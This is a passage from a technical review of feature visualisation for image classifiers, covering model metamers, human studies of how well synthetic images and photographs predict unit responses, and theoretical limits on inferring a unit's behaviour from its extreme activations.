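where x_t is the target. The second term rewards images that look different from the target according to LPIPS, the distance fitted to human judgements of patches. For the robust ResNet-50, the share of results that LPIPS placed closer to the target than to the starting noise fell from 51 to 14 per cent. For a robust ResNet-18 it fell from 42 per cent to almost zero. Unlike images with similar representations seem to exist for robust networks too, and a search simply has to look for them.

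The percentages need careful interpretation because LPIPS was part of the search objective and was also used to score the results. LPIPS is based on neural networks, so the search could have changed its score without producing an image that people would call different. On the ordinary inversions, LPIPS also gave a much lower figure than human workers did, about 54 per cent compared with 99.5 per cent. Nanda and colleagues did not survey people about the new images, but they show examples for robust networks that look nothing like the target. Those examples are enough to count against the suggestion that matching representations require similar content.

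Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested more networks and more layers. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image whose activations at some stage of a network match those of a natural image. Feather and colleagues started each search from noise. They accepted the result only if its activations matched those of the natural image far better than random pairs matched, and if the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

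For all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, people recognised metamers from deeper stages less well, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages, though the networks still labelled the metamers correctly. Training without labels gave similar results. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-stage metamers of every robust network less well than natural images. Naming an object is harder than choosing between a photograph and noise, which probably explains much of the difference from Nanda and colleagues' 99.5 per cent.

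Feather and colleagues also tested whether a regulariser could make metamers as recognisable as adversarial training does. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search made a standard AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, but less so than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet. Adversarial training must therefore do more than remove fine noise from the images.

The remaining mismatch seems to come largely from quirks of individual networks. Other networks also failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and across all the networks, the metamers that people recognised were mostly those that other networks recognised. Other networks were better at recognising metamers from robust networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the invariances specific to a network.

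*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) used this idea to make recognisable metamers without relying on robust training. The search matches the activations of several networks, switching between them every few steps, so that the image does not depend on the quirks of just one. Late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but those of groups of convolutional networks could look natural. As with adversarial training, the gain in readability has a drawback, because the images show what several networks have in common but not what is particular to each.

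In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) studied the class-score units of a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one with a limit of 3. They used an image generator for both networks, so any extra realism it added could benefit both sets of images. People sorted the images that maximised the robust network's units into 12 categories about as accurately as they sorted photographs, but they sorted the standard network's images less accurately.

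The researchers then searched for images that kept a unit's activation roughly constant while changing the representation at an earlier stage as much as possible. Changing the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, changing a middle layer altered texture, and changing a late layer altered pose or the number of objects. As the changed layer got deeper, people found the robust network's images harder to recognise and the standard network's easier, so the robust network's advantage shrank. The activations were not held exactly constant (in one test they fell by about a third), so some of these images lie at the edge of the unit's invariance. The result still shows that a recognisable maximising image is a poor guide to how human-like the unit's other invariances are.

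This decline may be specific to one kind of adversarial training. Tausani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value instead of the overall length of the change. Its images stayed recognisable, or became more so, with depth. However, that test used other robust networks rather than people to judge the images.

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published the least favourable evidence so far, using classifiers trained with a limit on each pixel value. On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers they targeted agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The design forces these four scores to average about 50, because whenever people agree with one classifier of a pair, they disagree with the other. The closeness of the scores is informative because, according to the researchers'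 simulations, a classifier that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86 per cent.

Among the 17 other robust classifiers in the study, accuracy under attack had no significant relation to agreement with people either. Feather and colleagues had similarly found no significant correlation (0.31) between resistance to attack and the recognisability of metamers in 25 robust networks.

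Reznik and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which fixes the network's answer only within a small distance of each training image and does not constrain the category boundaries elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues had found that the benefits of robust training extend well beyond that distance, and the tests with people confirm that they often do. But the training does not require this, and a targeted search can find exceptions.

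## Whether the pictures help people predict a unit's response

Engstrom and colleagues and Olah and colleagues judged their pictures by how recognisable they looked. But a person can recognise a dog's snout and still not know which photographs will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this by asking people to predict how GoogLeNet's channels would respond to new photographs.

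### Choosing between two photographs

In the standard version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine from the opposite extreme. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between the two sets, and the participant had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel. Chance accuracy was 50%. Participants had no time limit, rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and learned the correct answer after each trial. The references were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' published settings and the diversity term.

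The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and 45 channels spread over nine layers. With no reference images, participants did little better than chance. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with real photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them. When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs and chose the highest confidence rating far more often.

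The second experiment had 23 participants, ten experts and 13 lay people. It covered 80 channels from five layers and varied how many references participants saw and whether these included weakly activating ones.

| Experiment | References | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 1 strong | 65% | 73% |

(The paper's main text gives 64 per cent instead of 65 for a single synthetic image.) Real references were better than synthetic ones in all four arrangements, and adding more references helped most when they were real. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people.

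With nine strong and nine weak references, accuracy for synthetic images was ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while accuracy for real images hardly changed. The two experiments used different selections of channels, so the usefulness of synthetic images may depend heavily on the choice of channels.

Published visualisations often show units that researchers picked for their clarity. The first experiment included nine such channels, mostly chosen by Olah and colleagues. Participants did slightly better on them than on random channels, but the difference was not significant for either type of reference. With only nine of these channels and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage, but it does suggest that the published examples do not differ greatly from typical ones.

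People disagreed much more about whether the pictures made sense. They rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained the real ones on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral, even though all three channels they rated were hand-picked. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

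*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines *explanation utility* as people's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without it. If accuracy without references was about 50 per cent, the utility in the first experiment was roughly 32 percentage points for synthetic images and 42 for real ones. Synthetic images therefore helped a great deal on this task, but less than real photographs, which anyone can find by running the network on a collection of images.

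### Extremes, resemblance and elimination

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy so that they could estimate the most that the images could help. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the channel. They took the strongly activating choice from ranks 91 to 110 and the other from the 20 weakest. For a channel that responds to stripes, this might mean choosing between a zebra and an empty sky.

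Accuracy drops quickly when the choices are less extreme. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on two versions of ResNet-50 with photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy with real references fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic references fell almost to chance, even though these photographs still activate the unit more than about 99% of others do. The test would be unfair if the photographs activated the unit for a different reason than the references do. The researchers thought this unlikely because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. However, a smooth curve does not rule this out, because two kinds of image can have overlapping activations.

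Real references may also have an unfair advantage, because they come from the same collection as the photographs people must choose between. Suppose a unit responds to fur and its strongest photographs are all of spaniels. A participant can match one spaniel to another without realising that the fur matters. Synthetic images of fur would show the cause more directly, but the participant would have to look for fur in the photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of such explanations is to understand how units behave on natural images. This justifies testing people on photographs, but a high score doesn't show that they have identified the cause. A better test of that would use an image like the spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur that activated one of Olah and colleagues' units.

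Resemblance alone is enough to solve the task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, the distance trained on human judgements of whole images. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of references E. If q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating choices, and E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of references, the probability of a correct answer is

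p = σ(α [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to human scores. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.4. The sum in brackets is 0.35, which is above zero, so the correct answer is the more likely one.

A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices. With real references, it correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on the same units, and noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to find the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and tested these on 236 new participants, whose accuracy differed as predicted. People's results on this task look much like those of a program that only compares images, though people may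 still think about what a unit responds to.

Participants can also find the answer by elimination, rejecting the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept those references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

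The same team had tried to prevent this in an earlier paper, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024). They chose weakly activating references from the same categories as the strong ones, so that participants could not simply separate, for example, fish from dogs. Accuracy for ResNet-50's units was 76.2 per cent with this control and 78.8 per cent without it. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the control had only partly worked.

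### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If synthetic images isolate the causes of a unit's response, as Olah and colleagues argue, people who see them should be able to predict how the unit's activation will change when someone alters a photograph.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The study involved 323 crowd workers, of whom 50 in each of the five conditions gave answers that passed the quality checks.

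| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Real photographs, mixed sets or blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The abstract gives 68 per cent for synthetic images. The mixed sets combined five photographs with four synthetic images. The blurred photographs left only the most important patch sharp, which should have pointed people to the cause. Every type of reference image improved accuracy, but none was significantly better than the others.

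The utility of synthetic images was therefore about 7 points on this task, compared with roughly 32 on the easier one. Simple rules were almost as accurate without any references. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy where the square covered the more uniform area. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so careless workers do not explain the low scores.

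Real references had an advantage of at least eight points when people chose between different photographs, but they had none in the occlusion task. Both copies in that task came from the same photograph, so people could not choose between them by matching the overall subject to the references. This supports the suspicion that resemblance explained part of the earlier advantage. The evidence is indirect, though, because the occlusion task was also harder, and margins of error of 3 to 5 points could have hidden a small difference in either direction.

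The test is also too coarse to rule out every causal benefit. The square covers about 16 per cent of a 224 × 224 image, so it could hide a dog's eye and much of its face together. Knowing that a unit responded only to the eye would then help little. The result counts against the claim that synthetic images make people much better at predicting the effects of large changes, but it is only weak evidence about small ones.

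Other kinds of synthetic image may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar occlusion test with 174 participants, using VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The test included MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at its natural level. Both the type of visualisation and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so the figures for GoogLeNet and one method may not apply to other networks or methods.

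### Larger and newer networks

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used Borowski and colleagues' task to test whether larger networks, and networks trained on more data, are easier to interpret. There was reason to expect so, because features have less need to share a unit when a network has more units, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. The nine networks tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

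With real references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were somewhat harder. Synthetic references helped less than real ones in every network where the researchers tested both, and they tended to help less in more accurate classifiers. This decline might partly reflect the method of making synthetic images, which earlier researchers had refined mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but could not revisit every setting. They made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

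The Machine Interpretability Score let Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel make a much larger comparison, covering more than 70 million units in 835 networks, with real images as references. GoogLeNet scored highest, and network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. The clearest units were about equally clear in most networks, so the averages differed mainly because some networks had more units that were very hard to interpret. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

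A similar pattern appeared within a single network, a ResNet-50, during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the score may partly measure how simple a unit's preferred images look.

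Comparisons between networks also depend on the baseline. In the 2023 study, people scored about 83 per cent with ResNet-50 and 80 per cent with ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the accuracy people reached with uninformative references, the order reversed, because ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But ResNet-50 also had less room for improvement. For both networks, the gain was about 57 per cent of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, so the safest reading is that this task cannot distinguish the two networks.

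A ranking based on single units can also change when researchers test other directions. In their 2024 comparison, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that most activated a unit and approximated the layer's activations on them as combinations of ten directions, with no negative values. They then tested people on the direction that was most often the strongest. Of 481 participants recruited, 392 completed the three experiments successfully. With the control for categories in place, the results were:

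| Network | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The two networks look about equally interpretable when judged by their units, but ResNet-50 looks more interpretable when judged by the learned directions. The advantage of directions over units also increased with depth. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar advantage for principal components over single units in AlexNet.

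The study design may have favoured the learned directions. Colin and colleagues ranked only 2,900 photographs along each direction, which they had selected by how strongly or weakly they activated the original unit. A direction that looks coherent within that set might respond to other things in the full collection. In an exploratory analysis, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in their automated score between a layer's original units and the features of two types of sparse autoencoder.

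### Pointing to features and describing them in 2025 and 2026

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two other tasks to prevent people from answering by elimination. Participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine real photographs that activated it, and heat maps of where it responded in each. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the final representations of six vision transformers. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

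A click scored 50 if it landed where the response was average for that photograph and 100 if it landed where it was strongest. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
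| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose networks all scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they clicked least accurately for those features and agreed least about what the features were. Confidence and accuracy rose together in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, but these results show that people can feel they understand a feature when they do not.

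High ratings for pictures are encouraging, but they do not show that people could predict a unit's response to a new photograph. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, four people and two AI models rated images of 100 sparse-autoencoder features from 1 to 4 without knowing which method had produced them. They rated a new method, EnergyDPS, above MACO. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 people judged how well synthetic images matched a word or a set of photographs.

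Colin and colleagues tested six networks, too few to establish their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. Interpretability had correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 to −0.77 with accuracy at outlining objects. None was statistically significant, but all were negative, as in the automated comparison of 835 networks. Only a third test, of how well networks group the parts of an object, gave correlations near zero. The click score correlated more strongly, at 0.91, with how concentrated a feature's response was in one part of the image. Everyone saw synthetic images, photographs and heat maps together, so the study cannot show how much the synthetic images contributed.

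Other researchers test written descriptions of units instead of pictures, usually by asking people whether a description fits the photographs that activate the unit most. "Dog" would pass this test for a unit that responds only to spaniels, although most dogs would not activate it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, therefore measured how well a description predicts activations across the whole range of photographs. They tested five automatic description methods on 100 units from the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. For each description, they had crowd workers mark which of 90 photographs contained the thing it named, then estimated the correlation between these marks and the unit's activation.

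The best method averaged a correlation of only 0.19, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variance in activation. Some of the shortfall comes from the workers, who were wrong about 13 per cent of the time in a preliminary test. These errors matter most for rare things, because false marks can easily outnumber true ones, although the researchers reduced the problem by how they chose the photographs and combined the answers. Each description was also limited to a single concept. In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, one method's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could combine concepts, using an average of 4.4 per unit.

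## Whether a maximising image can reveal the rest of a unit's behaviour

A synthetic image, like a written description, can fit a unit's strongest responses and still be a poor guide to the rest, because activation maximisation only finds a point where the response is high. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked whether synthetic images activate a network's layers the way photographs do. They also proved limits on what anyone can infer about a function from its highest and lowest points.

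### Comparing activations layer by layer

Suppose a synthetic image maximises GoogLeNet's logit for a kind of cat. If the image contains what makes photographs of that cat score highly, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as they do, such as units for paws or whiskers. But it could also raise the logit through units that those photographs hardly activate. The logit would be high in both cases, so the difference would be visible only in the earlier layers.

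Geirhos and colleagues made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes and recorded GoogLeNet's activations at 138 stages. They compared images by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two images put a layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For each stage they calculated the average similarity between two photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between a visualisation and photographs of its class (s_vis). They then rescaled the result:

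score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. If s_same were 0.30, s_diff 0.20 and s_vis 0.22, the score would be 0.2. Geirhos and colleagues used only ten classes and a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing every pair in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years.

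Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues report that the network processed visualisations very differently from photographs through roughly the first two thirds of its layers. In those layers, it processed visualisations of a class about as differently from photographs of that class as it did photographs of other classes. The processing became more similar near the end of the network, but some increase there is unavoidable because the search maximises the final logit.

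*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with a different correlation measure, and ordinary visualisations again did badly in most layers. *VITAL* found a mismatch even in the penultimate layer. Photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters on a t-SNE map of representations, but visualisations made with the Fourier method all sat together, away from every photograph. Such maps distort distances, so this is only a rough indication.

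A reviewer asked whether visualisations fail the check only because they differ from the network's training images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated s_same and s_diff with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

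This control is weaker than it looks because it compared photographs from the same unfamiliar collection, whereas the original check compared synthetic images with ordinary photographs. A closer control would compare unusual pictures of a class, such as drawings, with ordinary photographs of it. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that visualisations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

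### What a low score means

The comparison takes position into account. GoogLeNet's first convolution produces 802,816 activations, and a cat's ear in the top left corner activates different neurons from one in the bottom right. Even photographs of the same class may therefore produce dissimilar activations in early layers. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few stages where s_same and s_diff differed by less than 0.01. If the gap at a remaining stage were only slightly larger, a tiny change in similarity would move the score from 0 to 1.

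Photographs of the same class also share things that do not raise the class's logit. Many photographs of aeroplanes contain sky, for example. If the sky has no effect on the logit, a visualisation without sky would be less similar to the photographs, but Olah and colleagues see leaving out such things as the advantage of synthetic images.

A visualisation can also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualisation. The aeroplane example suggests that it may not be strictly necessary either.

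The check is good evidence that these visualisations raise the logit in an unusual way, since missing backgrounds alone are unlikely to remove all the similarity in so many layers. It is weaker evidence that they show the wrong features. The check covers only class logits in one network, and Geirhos and colleagues say other networks might give different results.

*Feature Accentuation* shows that synthetic images can pass. Its search starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

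a(τ(x)) − λ ‖A(τ(x)) − A(τ(x₀))‖,

where a is the response under study, A is the vector of activations in an early layer and τ is a random transformation applied to both images. The penalty keeps the early activations close to those of the photograph. With a moderate λ, the results resembled photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled one another. When λ was zero, they drifted towards ordinary visualisations.

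This success is partly built in, because the penalty directly rewards natural activations. An unaltered photograph would also pass, but would reveal nothing new. Images that pass can still mislead. "School bus" was among the logits that an iguana photograph lowered most. When the search raised that logit, the picture changed considerably, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had seen something like a bus in the original. *Feature Accentuation* warns that realism does not guarantee a good explanation, and people predicted responses only slightly better with its images than with dataset examples (58.4 against 55.9 per cent).

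### What the two extreme points determine

For the theoretical part, Geirhos and colleagues assume that feature visualisation works perfectly. Let f(x) be a unit's response to an image x, with all pixel values and responses between 0 and 1. The method returns the images with the lowest and highest responses, along with those responses, f_min and f_max. Someone then uses this information, by any rule they like, to predict the response to every other image.

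The simplest rule is to guess the midpoint, m = (f_min + f_max) / 2, every time. No response lies outside the range, so

|f(x) − m| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2.

This rule does not use the two images. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no rule that uses them can guarantee a smaller error.

A function of a single number shows why. Compare f(x) = x with

g(x) = 0.01x + 99 · max(0, x − 0.99),

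which rises slowly to 0.0099 at x = 0.99 and then climbs steeply to 1.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0099 | 1 |

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. A perfect visualisation would therefore be the same for both, so any rule that predicts behaviour from it would make the same predictions for both. At x = 0.9 the true values are 0.9 and 0.009, so the prediction must be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them. Making g flatter and moving its bend closer to x = 1 brings this unavoidable error arbitrarily close to 0.5. The function g is also simple enough for a neural network with two hidden units to compute exactly.

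If x were the amount of dog-fur texture in an image, f would respond to any amount of fur, while g would respond strongly only to images that are almost entirely fur. The same picture of fur would maximise both. Geirhos and colleagues observed that visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so most photographs may lie in the range where f and g differ.

Geirhos and colleagues worked out whether knowing more about the function would help. They also considered the easier task of telling only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

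| What one knows about the function | Can one predict f(x), exactly or within a small error? | Can one tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it only rises or only falls) | No | No |
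| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule is reliable for every function of that kind and every image, though some predictions can still be safe. For example, a convex function with the same extremes as f and g cannot rise above the straight line between them, so at x = 0.4 its value is at most 0.4, which is closer to the minimum than to the maximum.

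For convex functions, the published theorem shows only that the worst-case error is at least a quarter of the range, rather than half. But f and g are both convex and differ by 0.98 at x = 0.99, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. Convexity therefore reduces the worst-case error less than the theorem alone suggests.

The result for affine functions is more surprising, because a single linear unit is about as simple as a unit can be. Take an image with two pixels and the functions

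A = 0.01 + 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ and B = 0.99 + 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂.

Two linear units, A and B, can both be highest when the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, and lowest when the values are swapped, yet differ when both pixels are 1, where A is 0.99 and B is 0.01. If pixel values can only range from 0 to 1, the maximising image sets each pixel to one end of its range, so it shows whether each weight is positive or negative but not how large it is. Erhan and colleagues avoid this problem by capping the image's norm (its length as a vector), which makes the best image proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularisation could make affine functions predictable. A constraint on the search can add information about a linear unit, but nobody has shown that it does the same for units deep in a network.

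A limit on the slope helps if it is low enough. Suppose we knew that a function had the same extremes as f and g, and that its slope never exceeded 1.1. That would rule out g, whose slope reaches 99, and we could predict every value to within 0.05. With a limit of 2 or more, the worst-case error would again be half the range.

Image classifiers can be far steeper than that. If a change of 0.007 to each pixel value raises a class probability from near 0 to near 1, the slope reaches at least 140, measured against the largest change in any pixel. Ordinary training does not seem to keep the slope low. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) estimated lower bounds on the maximum slope of three ResNet-50 networks, and the bounds were still rising in the last third of training. Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks with a lower maximum slope tend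 to be more resistant to adversarial examples. Visualisations of robust networks might therefore be more informative, but this tendency doesn't show that any robust network's slope is low enough for reliable predictions.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems prove that a misleading function always exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Even the result for trained networks has this limitation, because its proof allows any training data. For any piecewise linear function, one can construct a dataset that the function fits best. GoogLeNet was trained on photographs, which presumably rules out many of the misleading functions.

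Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that many similar ones exist. They do not say how often training produces such functions, since answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data. Some parts of a classifier behave rather like g. Softmax, for example, keeps a class's probability near 0 while the class's logit is well below the highest one, then raises the probability quickly as the logit approaches the highest.

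Borowski and colleagues found that people shown synthetic images could predict units' responses well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues reconcile this with the theory by suggesting that a person's way of reading the pictures may happen to suit the units in the test. For every function that the person predicts correctly, there is another with the same visualisation that the person would get wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which of the two a unit computes.

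This reply defends the theorem but does not show that visualisations mislead people in practice. Borowski and colleagues tested many randomly chosen channels, and if misleading ones had been as common as helpful ones, average accuracy would have been near chance. People therefore seem to guess the behaviour of trained units correctly more often than they would that of arbitrary functions.

Their task, however, used photographs from near the two ends of each channel's range. The functions f and g agree at the ends and differ in between, so success on that task is little evidence of how a channel behaves in the middle of its range. This could explain why accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, although such photographs could also be harder to judge for other reasons.

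The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet for which earlier experiments had measured human accuracy. For each unit, they started activation maximisation from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps, which would be zero for a perfectly linear unit. Units with smaller angles during the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy.

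Over all 512 steps, the correlation was weaker and not significant. Another measure of linearity, based on how far the search strayed from a straight path, had almost no relation to accuracy (0.02). With several measures and path lengths to choose from, one significant result could easily be a coincidence, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

### Behaviour in the middle of the range

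O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, give an example in which weaker responses reveal something that the strongest ones do not. They trained a small classifier on pictures of white squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60 per cent of the training pictures, the position matched the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

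They then ranked test pictures by the logit for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. Of six pictures drawn at random from those with a logit close to zero, three showed other shapes, all on the left. Being on the left had apparently raised the logit for these shapes. Someone who saw only the top pictures would have concluded that the logit depended on shape and perhaps size, and missed the effect of position.

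Six pictures are a very small sample, but deep-feature similarity supports the same conclusion. O'Mahony and colleagues compared the penultimate-layer representations of 1,000 test pictures and found that they grouped clearly by shape and faintly by position. The grouping by position was absent in a network trained without the bias. These pictures came from the dataset and were not synthetic, but a search for the highest "square" logit concentrates on the same end of the range.

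Dataset examples can mislead in much the same way as visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues note that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly would pass their layer-by-layer check almost by definition, since they are photographs, but that the impossibility results also apply to them. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near those points.

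Neuroscientists have a related concern about biological neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes experiments on macaque visual cortex that used computer models of neurons to synthesise the images predicted to excite each neuron most and least. The images that excite a neuron least can reveal more about what it responds to, particularly if it responds in a graded way to most images. For such units, a minimising image is worth making as well, but the two images together still don't show how the unit behaves in the middle of its range.

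### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They recommend always combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples, and running their layer-by-layer check on any new visualisation method. They advise against relying on visualisations to audit a network somebody else trained, because someone can alter a network to make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

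In the example with f and g, the maximising image would suggest that the unit responds to fur. Measuring the response to an image with x = 0.5 would then distinguish the two functions, since f would give 0.5 and g would give 0.005. Such measurements take little compute in a real network because each requires only one pass through it, but it is difficult to choose images that vary in the right respect.

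*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes such measurements for units that seem to respond to images with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. This pattern often occurs at the edge of an object, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, but the units can also respond where the level of detail changes without such an edge. To measure responses over a range of images, the researchers generated patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low one on the other. They then plotted tuning curves, which show how a unit's activation changes as one property of the image varies.

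*Curve Detectors* presents similar tests with artificial curves as its strongest evidence that the response of GoogLeNet's curve units doesn't depend on other properties of the image. The researchers also sorted photographs from across the range of activations, not just the top, to look for unrelated things that might activate the units. Weak responses mostly came from edges and angles, which partly resemble curves, and the researchers concluded that any unrelated function would have to be rare.

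## Matching real activations instead of maximising one unit

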